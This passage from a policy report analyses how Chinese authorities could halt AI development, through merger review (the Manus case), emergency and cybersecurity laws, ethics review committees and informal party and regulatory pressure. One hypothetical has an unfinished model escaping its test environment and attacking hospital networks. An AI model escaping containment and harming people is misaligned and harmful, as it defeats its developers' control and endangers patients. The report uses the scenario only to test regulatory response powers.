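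Why Chinese law applied is less obvious, since an American company was buying a Singaporean one. The 2020 Measures cover investment that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly". The office referred to the Manus "project" and named no company. Chambers and Partners infer that officials treated the Chinese team, its research and the later Singapore business as one continuous project, so buying the Singaporean company counted as indirect investment in a Chinese one. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, suggests that officials worried about losing AI technology, data and skilled engineers to a US competitor. Both explanations are plausible, but the order does not confirm either of them.

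Officials also had some leverage over the people involved. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026) reported that two co-founders had been unable to leave China since March. According to Chambers and Partners, the original press report described advice to stay, not a formal exit ban, and MOFCOM said in April that it was not aware of the matter. Such informal advice could have been enough to make the founders cooperate, whether or not they thought the order applied in Singapore.

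Carrying out the order took months. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that by 11 June, Meta had separated its data from Manus and told staff to phase the product out, while the founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back. A week later, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026) reported a $2 billion buyback plan by early investors, including Tencent. Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China.

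On 11 August Manus told its users that it would be independent again. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) reported that on 23 and 24 August the company would delete some users' data from the period of Meta's ownership, which began on 29 December 2025. Those users could back up their data beforehand and restore it on 25 August. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that by early September the company was operating under its original founding team.

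The NDRC issued its order 119 days after the deal was announced, and the parties took almost as long again to reach the deletion of data. This timeline is a reasonable guide to how fast the Chinese authorities can undo a complicated transaction, but not to how fast they can stop a computation, which requires far less work. The case is more useful for thinking about a permanent ban, because officials would have as much trouble confirming that every checkpoint was gone as confirming that Meta's engineers had kept nothing they learned from Manus.

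The order also left Manus free to keep developing and selling its product. It restricted who could own the technology, and officials seem to have wanted it to remain Chinese-owned. The case shows that Beijing is willing to disrupt an expensive AI deal at short notice, but it offers little evidence of whether Beijing would stop a Chinese company from developing a technology.

FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from a Washington research institute, reported in July that officials were still investigating possible breaches of export control law in the Manus case after the unwinding had begun. It also cited a Reuters report that MOFCOM had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu's international name) to discuss export controls on both closed and open Chinese models. FDD linked these talks to concern about the hacking abilities of the most advanced models.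 Export controls could limit who receives such a model abroad, but a developer could keep training it in China.

### Who can declare an emergency

Chinese law distinguishes a state of emergency, a constitutional measure, from an emergency response, which local governments regularly start after floods and factory explosions.

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on a state of emergency for the whole country or an entire province, and the president then declares it. The State Council can decide on one for part of a province. Under Article 65 of the National Security Law, the responsible bodies can use special measures to restrict the rights of citizens and organisations, as far as statutes or the Standing Committee allow. These measures could easily include a ban on training AI models. But China closed whole cities during the Covid-19 epidemic without declaring a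 state of emergency, so its leaders would be unlikely to need one to stop training at a data centre.

The state's ordinary emergency powers come from the Emergency Response Law, which the legislature revised in June 2024 with effect from 1 November. The law defines an emergency as a sudden event that causes or may cause serious harm to society and calls for emergency measures. It covers natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and "social security" incidents (threats to public order, such as terrorist attacks). AI has no category of its own. If a model accidentally caused a power failure, the failure would probably count as an accident. If criminals used a model to attack a city's hospitals, the attack would probably count as a social security incident.

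An emergency response does not require a declaration by the legislature. The county government where the event happens has to act at once and report to higher levels. Higher-level governments take over when an incident is larger or crosses administrative boundaries, and the State Council leads the response to the most serious ones. A local government in Inner Mongolia could therefore start a response before the central government had reached a position.

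The National Security Law has a parallel system for events that endanger national security. Under Article 63, central departments and local governments start emergency plans and take control measures as the party's national security leadership directs. Article 79 requires companies to cooperate with security measures needed for national security work. This duty is open-ended, and the law itself sets no fine for refusing. Article 81 provides compensation for assets a company loses by supporting such work, which might matter to a developer that had spent 60 million yuan on an unfinished training run.

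### Measures that could stop computing

Several measures in the Emergency Response Law would stop a training run. After an accident or disaster, the government in charge can prohibit or restrict the use of equipment and facilities, close premises, and suspend business activities that could make the harm worse. After a social security incident, it can take control of equipment, buildings and the electricity supply in a particular area. These powers fit data centres fairly well, although the legislators probably had chemical plants and riots in mind.

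Governments can also requisition equipment that they urgently need to deal with an emergency. Officials might take over the Inner Mongolia cluster to run a disease model or analyse a cyberattack. The developer would lose its chips during that time, but officials would have to return them afterwards. Requisition is a poor tool for simply stopping a dangerous model, because officials can only take machines that they need for the emergency response.

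The Cybersecurity Law has its own emergency chapter. When the risk of a cybersecurity incident rises, Article 56 directs provincial authorities to gather information, assess the danger and issue public warnings, but does not let them shut anything down. Once an incident has occurred, Article 57 directs them to require network operators to take "technical measures and other necessary measures" to remove the danger and prevent further harm. Those measures would include switching off the machines causing the harm. If the incident grows into a wider emergency, Article 59 refers officials to the Emergency Response Law.

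Article 60 lets the State Council decide on or approve temporary restrictions on network communications in specified regions to protect national security and public order or to deal with a major public security incident. The state used such restrictions long before the law existed. After riots in Urumqi in July 2009, the authorities cut off most internet access in Xinjiang for about ten months.

The developer's run could continue even if Inner Mongolia's internet were cut off, because the chips exchange their results over a network inside the data centre and the dataset is stored there. But the engineers in Hangzhou would lose their remote connection, and without them the job would probably stop fairly soon at a hardware fault that the software could not handle. The State Council might argue that links between chips also count as network communications, because the law defines a network very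 broadly. A local order to stop using the equipment would be simpler and would not disconnect millions of other people.

The main advantage of all these measures is speed. Officials do not have to offer a hearing or wait for a deadline to expire, so the delay depends mostly on how soon they recognise the emergency and reach the right people. But the law requires measures to be proportionate to the nature and scale of the possible harm, and officials who have a choice must pick the measure that best protects people's and companies' rights. If disconnecting a model from the internet would remove the danger, a developer could object to an order that also stopped its training.

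### AI in the emergency plans

Planning for AI emergencies has moved faster than the law. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) traces this planning to Xi Jinping, who told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that China should set up systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI.

China's new national emergency plan, issued in February 2025, lists AI security with earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang and colleagues read this as a sign that the authorities take catastrophic AI risks seriously. They may be right, but the listing only calls for monitoring and prevention. It does not define an AI emergency for local officials or authorise anyone to close a laboratory, and a plan could not create that power without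 a basis in law.

The most detailed document is a guide on emergencies in generative AI services, which the national cybersecurity standards committee drafted in December 2024 and issued in September 2025. It sorts incidents into ten categories, taken from a national standard on cybersecurity incidents, and ranks them at four levels of severity. It covers incidents such as AI-generated cyberattacks, model tampering and backdoors. Under the guide, providers should monitor their models' inputs and outputs automatically and in real time.

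The guide follows the four phases of the Emergency Response Law: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. A company can use it to decide whom to call and how urgently. But it is guidance for service providers, so it gives officials no new power, and a high severity rating does not by itself trigger a halt. The Hangzhou developer has no service to monitor, but its engineers might use the guide voluntarily if they discovered that someone had planted a backdoor in its model during training.

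Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's arrangements for reducing catastrophic risk during research and development remain underdeveloped. They want regulators to require developers to test models for dangerous abilities and commit to safety measures in advance. Without such requirements, the authorities would have to rely on a company to recognise and report an emergency in its own unreleased model.

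### Risks that have not yet materialised

Article 59 of the National Security Law and Article 24 of the Data Security Law both cover activities that "may affect" national security, so an alarming test result would be enough to start a security review. Emergency powers require an event that has happened or is about to happen, but officials need not wait for casualties, because the Emergency Response Law includes events that "may cause" serious harm.

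When an emergency is imminent or has become more likely, local governments can issue a warning at one of four levels. At the two highest levels, they can evacuate people and close places that the emergency is likely to affect. This power is better suited to protecting places in danger, such as a town downstream of a weakening dam, than to shutting down the source of the danger. To close a data centre during the warning period, an official would have to rely on a general reference to other necessary precautions provided for in laws and rules.

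The law's chapter on prevention may be more useful. Governments must survey and inspect sources of danger that could easily lead to a disaster, an accident or a public health incident, and order the companies responsible to take precautions. A city government could try to classify a dangerous model as such a source. It might then reasonably require the developer to restrict access to the checkpoints, keep the cluster offline and test the model more often. An order to stop development altogether would be hard to describe as a precaution, at least until milder steps had failed.

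Suppose the Hangzhou developer's engineers find in the third month that the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Nobody has used it, so there has been no sudden event. The authorities' best formal option would be a data security review under the 2022 Measures, with an instruction to pause training during the review. The rules set no minimum time for the party commission's approval, so if the leadership agreed on the danger, the instruction could arrive within a day or two. The developer could argue that it is not a platform operator, but it would be arguing this to the body that had opened the review.

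If the unfinished model instead escaped from its test environment and broke into hospital networks in Inner Mongolia, officials would have a cybersecurity incident with victims. They could stop the run within hours by requiring the operator to cut off the machines under Article 57 of the Cybersecurity Law, prohibiting the use of the equipment under the Emergency Response Law, or asking the MPS for a special order under the 1994 regulations.

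Article 68 of the National Security Law requires officials to lift such control measures promptly once they have contained the threat. The developer could repair its test environment, help the hospitals recover and ask to resume from a checkpoint. Officials would have to open a security review or find a breach of the data laws to keep the run stopped after that.

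## Research ethics rules that apply to development itself

China's research ethics rules cover laboratory work, so they can apply to a developer before it has a product or users. By contrast, the Interim Measures exempt research that never reaches the public, and national security and emergency powers require at least a plausible threat to the country or to public safety. The ethics rules require a company to review risky projects before starting them and to keep checking the risks during the work. They also explicitly provide for suspending and terminating research.

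### What the Science and Technology Progress Law forbids

These rules are based on the Science and Technology Progress Law, whose current version took effect on 1 January 2022. Article 107 bans research, development and application activities (研究开发和应用活动) that endanger national security, harm the public interest, endanger human health, or violate research integrity or ethics, according to the Chinese text posted online by the Shanghai Development and Reform Commission. Training a model is clearly research and development, so officials could apply the ban without having to argue about whether training amounts to a service.

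The ban is broad, and the law does not specify how dangerous research has to be or how officials should establish the danger. A developer whose model could help someone make a virus might argue that training the model harms nobody and that only a malicious user would endanger human health. Officials could rebut this convincingly if the developer planned to publish the parameters, because the developer could not then stop such a user from running the model. Their case would be weaker if the developer kept the model on its own machines and was working on safeguards.

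Under Article 112, the researchers' employer or the competent government department orders a correction (责令改正) after a breach, regardless of who funded the research. China Daily's *Law of the People’s Republic of China on Scientific and Technological Progress* (2021), the legislature's English text, leaves out the employer. The department can also terminate or cancel the research concerned (终止或者撤销相关科学技术活动), but only if the offender has received public research funds or made illegal gains.

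The Hangzhou developer has neither if private investors are paying for its training run and the model has earned nothing. Even a small city research grant would change its position, because the article sets no minimum amount. It is less clear whether a subsidy for renting chips would count as research funding. If the developer later sold access to the model, officials might treat the income as illegal gains and terminate the project, but only after the training run had ended.

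Officials might try to get the same result with a correction order. They could argue that if the research itself is forbidden, the only way to correct it is to stop. The developer could reply that the legislature gave departments a separate power to terminate research and attached conditions to it, which would be pointless if any correction order could do the same. A pause while the developer removes a dangerous dataset or improves its security would fit the word "correction" reasonably well, but a permanent ban would not.

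The law is also vague about what happens if a private company ignores the order. In serious cases the department can publicise the breach and temporarily bar the company from publicly funded research and from applying for research permits. The department can also impose administrative penalties "according to law", but Article 112 specifies no fine or suspension of business for this kind of breach, so the department would need another statute that does. The science ministry's 2023 penalty rules cover breaches of the Progress Law and make its enforcement departments responsible for sealing and seizing property, but the ministry would need a higher-ranking law that allowed it to seal a training cluster.

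Article 109 makes officials liable to disciplinary action if they abuse their power to obstruct, restrict or suppress research. An official who has documented a danger has little to fear from this, but a local office acting on a rumour might want written backing from Beijing before interrupting a prominent company's work.

### The company's own ethics committee

The Trial Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review set out the detailed procedure. Ten bodies led by MOST, including MIIT and the science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission, issued the measures in September 2023, and they took effect on 1 December that year. According to MOST's notice, the party's Central Science and Technology Commission had approved the text.

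The *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, translated into English by CSET (2025), require review of research with human participants (including research that uses personal information), research with laboratory animals, and other work that may create ethical risks for life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. A large language model could need review on two grounds, because web text contains personal information and the finished model may affect public order.

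A company working on AI in an ethically sensitive field must set up a review committee with at least seven members. They must include technical, ethical and legal experts, both men and women, and people from outside the company. At least five members must attend a meeting, and two-thirds of those present must agree to a decision. The committee normally decides within 30 days of accepting an application.

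MIIT and nine other departments issued a version for AI, the Trial Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services, on 20 March 2026. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) announced them on 3 April. They apply to AI research and development in China that may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Under the full Chinese text, reprinted by the Institute of Physics, CAS (the Chinese Academy of Sciences), the project leader must submit the planned algorithms, data sources, test methods, expected products and users, a risk assessment and an emergency plan. The committee then considers human welfare, fairness, control and reliability, transparency, accountability and privacy.

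The measures do not list dangerous abilities as a separate subject of ethics review. A committee could consider a model's knowledge of viruses when it weighs the project's risks against its benefits, and it must check whether users can control the system and intervene in how it runs. But the measures set no test for dangerous abilities and no level at which the committee must refuse approval.

A small company can send its application to an outside "service centre" set up with the backing of a ministry or provincial department. Only two committee members need to review a new project that carries no more risk than everyday life, or a minor change to an approved plan that does not worsen the balance of risk and benefit. A developer that trains a new model every few months therefore has an incentive to describe each one as a minor change to the last.

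Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, a translation with commentary, describes the procedure as close to an administrative approval and compares the continuing supervision to that of medicines. Han Kun similarly says the measures turn ethical principles into procedural requirements that officials can enforce. Both are right that a company must now produce documents and decisions that others can check. But the comparison with medicines goes too far for most AI projects, because a state regulator decides whether to approve a drug, while a developer appoints and pays the committee that reviews its model.

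### Whether a general-purpose model needs expert review

For some projects, the committee's approval is only preliminary, and the company must then ask for a review by outside experts. A provincial department organises the review for private companies, and a ministry organises it for centrally owned ones. The panel has at least five members, two-thirds of whom must agree. It normally reports within 30 days.

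MIIT's explanation of the 2026 measures lists three kinds of development that need this second review:

- Systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health.
- Models, apps and systems that can mobilise the public and guide social attitudes.
- Highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

The departments kept these three AI entries word for word from the 2023 list, although models had become far more capable in the two and a half years since. They were the last three of seven entries on that list, and the other four concerned biology and brain implants.

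The second entry is the most likely to cover a general-purpose model. Its key phrase, 舆论社会动员能力 (the capacity to mobilise public opinion and society), resembles the broad test for algorithm filing. Here the phrase describes the model under development, and a good language model can write persuasive political messages. The Hangzhou developer could object that a model on a closed cluster has no audience to mobilise. That objection is weak if the developer plans to release the model, because the entry concerns development (研发), which normally happens before a model has an audience. It is stronger if the model will only design chips or control machinery.

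Under Article 5 of the 2023 measures, the developer's committee initially decides whether a project is on the list, and neither text requires it to ask the authorities for a ruling. The company normally saves up to 30 days by avoiding expert review.

Under Article 26 of the 2026 measures, companies need no longer undergo expert review (可不再开展专家复核), even for a listed project, if the rules on generative AI, deep synthesis or recommendation algorithms already require registration or filing that includes an ethics check. The equivalent 2023 exemption mentioned administrative approval but not registration or filing. MIIT presents the change as a way to reduce the burden on companies.

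It is unclear when the exemption starts. A developer that intends to register its chatbot might claim it while the model is still in training, even though the CAC will not test the model until it is finished. On a stricter reading, the exemption starts only once the CAC is supervising the project, so an unreleased model would still need expert review. The stricter reading makes more sense if the aim is to control risky development, but the looser one fits MIIT's stated aim of sparing companies a second check.

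Reviewing the Hangzhou developer's model for a virus risk would be harder to justify, because none of the three entries covers a model that gives scientific advice, however dangerous. The third comes closest, but it concerns systems meant to make decisions in risky settings, such as software that controls a vehicle.

MIIT and MOST can change the list "as needed" (动态调整), and the measures require no consultation or waiting period. By publishing a revised list, they could add the training of models above a certain size or with advanced biological knowledge. That would probably be faster than the four to seven months the CAC has needed to bring a new rule into force. New projects of these kinds would then have to pass a state-organised panel before they began, but the measures do not specify what would happen to a training run already under way.

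A company must also enter each listed project's plan and review results in a national ethics database within 30 days of approving the project, and report on its progress by 31 March each year. The CAC's registers record services, so this database is one of the few places where officials might read about a model before its release, though they would depend on the company to have classified the project correctly.

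### When the risks change during training

Under Article 17 of the 2026 measures, the project leader must watch for changes in ethical risk and report them promptly. The committee must conduct follow-up reviews, normally at least every 12 months, or every six months for listed projects. If necessary, it can decide to suspend or terminate (暂停或终止) the work.

A three-month training run could begin and end between two follow-up reviews, so a halt would usually depend on the project leader's report. If the Hangzhou engineers discovered in the third month that their model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the leader would tell the committee. Five members could meet that afternoon, and if four voted to suspend the run, engineers could save a checkpoint and stop the job the same day. Because the company would be suspending its own run, it would not need to give notice or hold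 a hearing, and no official would need to prove a breach. The measures also require a procedure for public emergencies, in which a review should normally take no more than 72 hours.

The weakness is that the people who must report the danger work for a company that has spent 60 million yuan on the training run. The company's ethics committee must be independent and include outsiders, but it may hear only what the engineers choose to tell it. Because the measures do not require suspension whenever the risks rise, the committee might reasonably vote to continue training with stricter access controls, or to let the run finish and forbid release.

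For a listed project, a major change in risk leads to a new committee review and another by outside experts. The committee decides whether the work should stop in the meantime.

### Overruling the committee

A provincial department can in effect overrule the committee if the project is on the list. Article 24 requires the committee to base its decision on the expert panel's opinion, so it could hardly approve a project the panel had rejected. If the panel objects before training begins, the developer cannot lawfully start. If the panel objects after a major change in risk, the committee would be expected to suspend or end the training run.

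No article lets a ministry reverse the committee's approval of an unlisted project. The ministry can supervise the committee, investigate complaints and point out faults in its procedure. To order a stop itself, it would have to use the Progress Law or one of the cybersecurity and data laws, to which Article 32 refers for penalties. The ethics measures were issued as joint notices, not by ministerial order, so they probably rank below departmental rules and cannot create penalties of their own.

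MOST's 2026 rules on investigating research misconduct (*科学技术活动违规行为调查处理规定*) look more forceful, but most of the violations they cover arise in state projects, such as false grant applications and improper subcontracting. The rules took effect on the day MIIT and its partners issued the AI measures. Article 15 lets authorities suspend or terminate a company's research. Article 29 requires suspension during an investigation if there is evidence that a violation has already had egregious effects (恶劣影响) or lost large amounts of public money. A privately financed model that nobody has used will rarely meet either condition. If it did, the developer could challenge the suspension as a penalty that rests only on a departmental rule.

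Officials would have a much easier case if the developer had skipped ethics review. Under Article 47 of the 2023 measures, starting research without the required approval is a violation, and the natural correction is to stop until the committee approves it. Since the developer is not under a ministry, Zhejiang's science and technology department would normally investigate. Suppose the department ordered a stop on 5 July 2027, with 31 days of training left. If the committee and then an expert panel each took 30 days, the developer could resume on 3 September and finish on 4 October.

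The penalty for carrying on regardless would be mild for a private company. Article 113 of the Progress Law provides for warnings and public criticism, but it allows only publicly funded research to be terminated. Serious offenders can lose access to public projects and be listed in a national database of research misconduct. The company might worry more about its next application to the CAC, because Geopolitechs reports that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm. A developer that skipped the review could therefore have trouble launching the model.

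In May 2026 MIIT began a pilot programme to find practical ways of carrying out ethics reviews in provinces with national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). A provincial department that has only just assembled its experts may find it hard to judge a frontier model within 30 days.

### The gene-editing case of 2018

The best-known Chinese order to stop research on ethical grounds predates all of these measures. On 25 November 2018 He Jiankui, a geneticist in Shenzhen, announced in a YouTube video that he had altered the genes of twin girls as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Research Professional News reported that he defended the work at a scientific summit in Hong Kong on 28 November, and that the authorities announced the suspension the next day, four days after the video.

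BusinessLive (2018) quoted a Xinhua announcement attributed to the health ministry, the science ministry and the China Association for Science and Technology. The three organisations had told the "relevant bodies" to temporarily halt the research of the people involved. DW's *China stops research into gene-editing after 'CRISPR baby'* (2018) opened by describing a stop to all research on editing human genes, but Xu Nanping, the vice-minister of science it quoted, mentioned only "relevant personnel". Xu had asked their organisation to suspend them. The order was therefore much narrower than some headlines suggested, and the government relied on an institution to carry it out.

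The suspension's legal basis was vague. Xu said the experiment had blatantly violated China's laws and regulations, as Dawn reported, and had crossed an ethical line, but the news reports do not name a provision. The authorities also suspended the work before establishing the facts. The health commission had only begun its investigation, and Sherman (2018) noted in *China Stops Controversial Human Gene-Editing Program* that nobody had yet independently confirmed the results.

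In December 2019, thirteen months after the order, a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. The charge concerned medical licensing, not research ethics. An amendment to the Criminal Law, in effect since March 2021, made it a crime to implant gene-edited human embryos. The 2023 ethics measures put basic research that alters the genes of human embryos on the list for expert review.

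For a developer with a dangerous model, the most relevant part of this history is that officials suspended research based on an unverified claim and worked out the law later. They might do the same if a company announced that its unreleased model could design a virus. But officials acted four days after He Jiankui announced the experiment himself, and the twins had already been born. A developer that said nothing could likewise finish training its model before the government knew about it.

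Suspending people also has less effect on a computation than on a laboratory. Embryo research stops when the scientists stop working, but a training job continues until it finishes or the hardware fails. An order modelled on the one in 2018 would have to require someone to stop the job and secure the checkpoints. The Hangzhou company's engineers could do both within minutes, but the company has no parent ministry or university to pass on the instruction. If its managers resisted, officials would have to involve the data-centre operator in Inner Mongolia.

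He Jiankui also had very little support. Marchione (2018), in *China halts work by team on gene-edited babies*, reported that leading scientists had declared it too soon to make permanent genetic changes that future generations could inherit. Chinese officials could stop the work without giving up an industry they wanted to build. But the state actively encourages training large models, and experts would probably disagree about whether one alarming test result justified stopping it. Settling that disagreement could easily take longer than four days.

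## Informal orders through party channels, summonses and guidance

Officials can telephone a company's founder and ask the company to stop something without first citing a law or settling a scientific dispute. Such requests leave few documents, so outsiders mostly learn about them from company statements, occasional official announcements and journalists' anonymous sources.

### How a request reaches a company

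A summons (*yuetan*) is a fairly formal meeting at which officials tell a company what to correct. Since 2015, CAC rules for summoning online news providers have required at least two officers to attend and keep a record. Officials often publicise the meeting afterwards as a warning to others. Because a summons is not a penalty, the company has no right to advance notice of the evidence or to a hearing, and it is doubtful whether a court would accept a lawsuit over it.

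Window guidance is looser. It is unpublished and usually oral. The term comes from central banking, where officials told commercial banks how much to lend without changing any published rule. An agency can give the same guidance to every large company in an industry on one day and drop it later without explanation. Recipients may not know whether the official is passing on a decision from the leadership or giving a personal opinion, so a cautious company will assume it comes from the leadership.

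The party also has a channel inside many companies. Its constitution calls for a party organisation wherever at least three full members work, and the Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for that organisation's activities. In state-owned companies, these organisations take part in major decisions. In private companies, they have the weaker role of carrying out party policy, seeing that the company obeys the law and supporting its "healthy development". The party secretary of a private AI company therefore has no formal power to veto a training run. But the secretary is often also a manager, and can quickly pass a message from the city's party committee to the chief executive.

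### Small shareholdings with special rights

The state can also gain influence over a company by buying shares in it. In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) studied 15 "AI national champions", which the science ministry chose between 2017 and 2019 to lead particular fields. The state's average shareholding in these companies was 6.17% in December 2024. Ten had no state shareholding, and the surveillance company Hikvision, at 41.6%, accounted for nearly half of the sum of the 15 percentages.

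A minority shareholder can still have influence. A subsidiary of the state-owned operator China Mobile holds roughly 12% of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that also builds language models. The investment agreement gave the subsidiary a seat on the board and on a new strategy committee, which advises on large investments and research priorities. The subsidiary could use the committee to question an expensive training run. However, it agreed not to increase its stake without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders.

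A "golden share" is a stake of about 1% that gives a state-linked investor special rights in a company, which can include a veto over investments and senior appointments. The party proposed such shares in 2013 for state media companies that were taking in private capital. According to Cheng and Lim, a fund controlled by the CAC has since bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba. In 2021 a company linked to the same fund took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary and appointed one of the subsidiary's directors.

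The low average in the study understates this kind of influence. Cheng and Lim counted state shares in the listed parent company where there was one, so they would miss a golden share in a subsidiary, and they recorded zero for both Tencent and Alibaba's cloud business. Their list of champions is also old and leaves out ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, which now train some of China's best-known models.

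Even so, a golden share would be poorly suited to stopping a training run that has already begun. A veto over investments is most useful before the company signs a contract for chips. Once training is under way, the state's director would have to persuade the board to abandon it, whereas a regulator could phone the chief executive sooner.

### Why companies comply

A company may have the right to refuse an informal request and still suffer for refusing. It will need the same officials to handle its next registration, and they can delay it without giving a reason. If it wants to sell shares in Hong Kong or New York, it must first file with the securities regulator. If it sells to hospitals, police forces or city governments, it may lose the next tender without learning why.

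*Move fast, but obey the rules*, a New York Times article from early 2026 carried by The Star, reports that Zhipu disclosed this exposure in the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing. Zhipu told investors that it was subject to at least half a dozen AI-related regulations and could not be sure regulators would always find it in compliance. A company in that position would not want to test how strictly officials could apply the rules.

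The invented figures for the Hangzhou developer help to show why these other interests matter. It has 30 million yuan left to spend on its run and expects 200 million from the Chinese public if the CAC registers the model, plus 20 million from other uses. Suppose officials tell it to stop for good and it considers finishing in secret. If *q* is the chance that they find out and refuse registration, finishing is worth

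200(1 − *q*) + 20 − 30 = 190 − 200*q* million yuan.

This stays positive until *q* reaches 0.95, so the threat to a single model would hardly deter the developer. If discovery would also destroy the rest of the business, worth a billion yuan, finishing is worth 190 − 1,200*q*, and the developer should stop once the chance of discovery exceeds about 16%. Officials can get obedience with rather poor monitoring if the company has enough to lose besides the model. A start-up with one model and no other business has less to lose, although its founders may have more at stake personally.

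Many founders have ties to the party-state that they would not want to damage. An older study that Cheng and Lim cite found that the founders or controllers of 95 of China's 100 largest private companies had formal ties. Pony Ma of Tencent, Robin Li of Baidu and Liu Qiangdong of the online retailer JD.com have held seats in the national legislature or its advisory body. A founder can use such a seat to lobby for the company, as Li did in 2022 when he asked for rules that would help self-driving cars reach the market. Holding a seat also makes it easier for officials to reach the founder and makes noncompliance harder to excuse.

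### Travel limits on AI staff

Controls on foreign travel also expose AI staff personally. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval before going abroad. On 28 September it reported, again from unnamed sources, that some spouses and children now needed approval too, even for short trips. *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), a summary of the second report by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, says officials had told well-known start-up founders and heads of strategically important companies about the wider limits. Officials had not banned all travel, and it was unclear whether the same rule applied to every family. A second Newtalk article, *愈管愈寬！* (2026), reports that the sources expected the list of people needing approval to grow.

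The published part of this policy is narrower. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), an AFP report, confirms that rules allowing exit bans on people thought to endanger "industrial" or technological security took effect on 15 September. The State Council issued them in July. According to Newtalk, the bans apply to Chinese citizens who have broken rules on export control or technology transfer and whose conduct may also endanger that security. This description does not cover an engineer who has broken no rule, or the engineer's ten-year-old child.

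The 2012 exit and entry law gives officials another legal basis, letting departments of the State Council bar people from leaving the country if they may endanger national security and interests. But a standing requirement to ask permission, explained to people privately, goes well beyond a decision about one person. If the reports are right, officials began restricting AI staff at least four months before the new rules took effect. China has long had similar limits for nuclear scientists, executives of state-owned companies and some university researchers, so the main change is that they now cover private companies.

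These limits keep knowledge in China and do not directly slow any training run. But they give officials a list of the people who could stop one, and control over something each of those people wants. The two Manus co-founders were reportedly in much the same position during the review of their company's sale.

### Ant Group's share sale

In autumn 2020, Ant Group, the financial company that grew out of Alibaba's payment service, was preparing the largest share sale in history. It planned to raise at least 34 billion US dollars in Shanghai and Hong Kong. The securities regulator approved the Shanghai listing on 21 October. Three days later, Jack Ma, who controlled Ant, gave a speech in Shanghai accusing regulators of stifling innovation.

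On 2 November the central bank and three other financial regulators summoned Ma and Ant's two top executives. The regulators announced the meeting that day but did not disclose what they had said in it. On the evening of 3 November, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing, citing the summons and changes in financial regulation. Ant then suspended its Hong Kong listing.

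These dates are on the public record, but the reason for the decision is less certain. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed Chinese officials, reported that Xi Jinping had personally ordered the halt after the speech. Financial regulators also had older, reasonable worries about Ant, which arranged large numbers of consumer loans while banks carried most of the risk.

The Ant case shows how fast a summons can work when the leadership supports it. The listing stopped about a day after the meeting, although a regulator had approved it less than two weeks before. The formal penalty came in July 2023, when regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries about 7.1 billion yuan. But Ant could not sell its shares without the exchange, which published a decision under its own rules. A training run needs no such admission to a market. For the Hangzhou developer, the nearest equivalent to the exchange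 is the data-centre operator.

Ant was also an early case in the wider crackdown on technology companies that Singer and Sheehan describe. The crackdown included a $2.8 billion fine for Alibaba and nearly destroyed private tutoring, an industry worth tens of billions. By the time large language models became important, technology founders in China had seen how much damage a conflict with regulators could do.

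### AI companies during the university entrance examination

During exam hours on 7 to 10 June 2025, the main chatbots would not help with photographs of test papers from the *gaokao*, the national university entrance examination. More than 13 million students take it each June. Ding (2025), in *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam*, reported that Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi had suspended photo recognition entirely during those hours. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still recognised ordinary pictures but refused exam questions. When asked why, the chatbots cited the fairness of the exam. Ding mentions no official order, though the education ministry had recently told students not to submit AI-generated answers in homework and tests.

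The companies did the same in 2026, and this time journalists asked them about it beforehand. City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026) reports their answers from 26 May. ByteDance's customer service expected to suspend photo-based problem-solving but had not received official notice. Baidu's business division had no directive either. An iFlytek representative had seen no concrete instructions but thought all the major models would probably have some limits.

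Three days later state television reported that all the main platforms would control exam-related functions. Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* reports that the education ministry, the CAC and the police had held a video conference on exam security in May and promised to act against cheating with advanced technology. Outside a test centre in Shenzhen on the morning of 7 June, two reporters from Southern Metropolis Daily sent Doubao a picture of a mock exam paper. One phone showed a message that the function was closed during exams, and the other showed that the upload had failed. Their article, *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？* (2026), reports that Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek also refused once the exam had begun.

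A commentary from Shandong's economic radio station, *科技向善，高考期间AI被“上锁”* (2026), calls the restriction a consensus among the companies. That may be accurate, but officials may also have sent notices between 26 and 29 May, or made their wishes clear in 2025 and not needed to repeat them. In each case, the companies were already planning to comply before they had anything in writing, so nobody can calculate how long they took to obey an instruction.

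The companies gave up very little. *大厂AI，激战高考* (2026), an article on the technology site of the broadcaster Phoenix, points out that users could still chat by text and have the apps identify scenery or food. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu were also promoting tools for revision and university applications to the same families who would have been furious about AI-assisted cheating. Doing what the government wanted therefore served the companies' commercial interests, which it would not do if officials asked them to end a training run costing tens of millions of yuan.

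### The instructions about Nvidia chips

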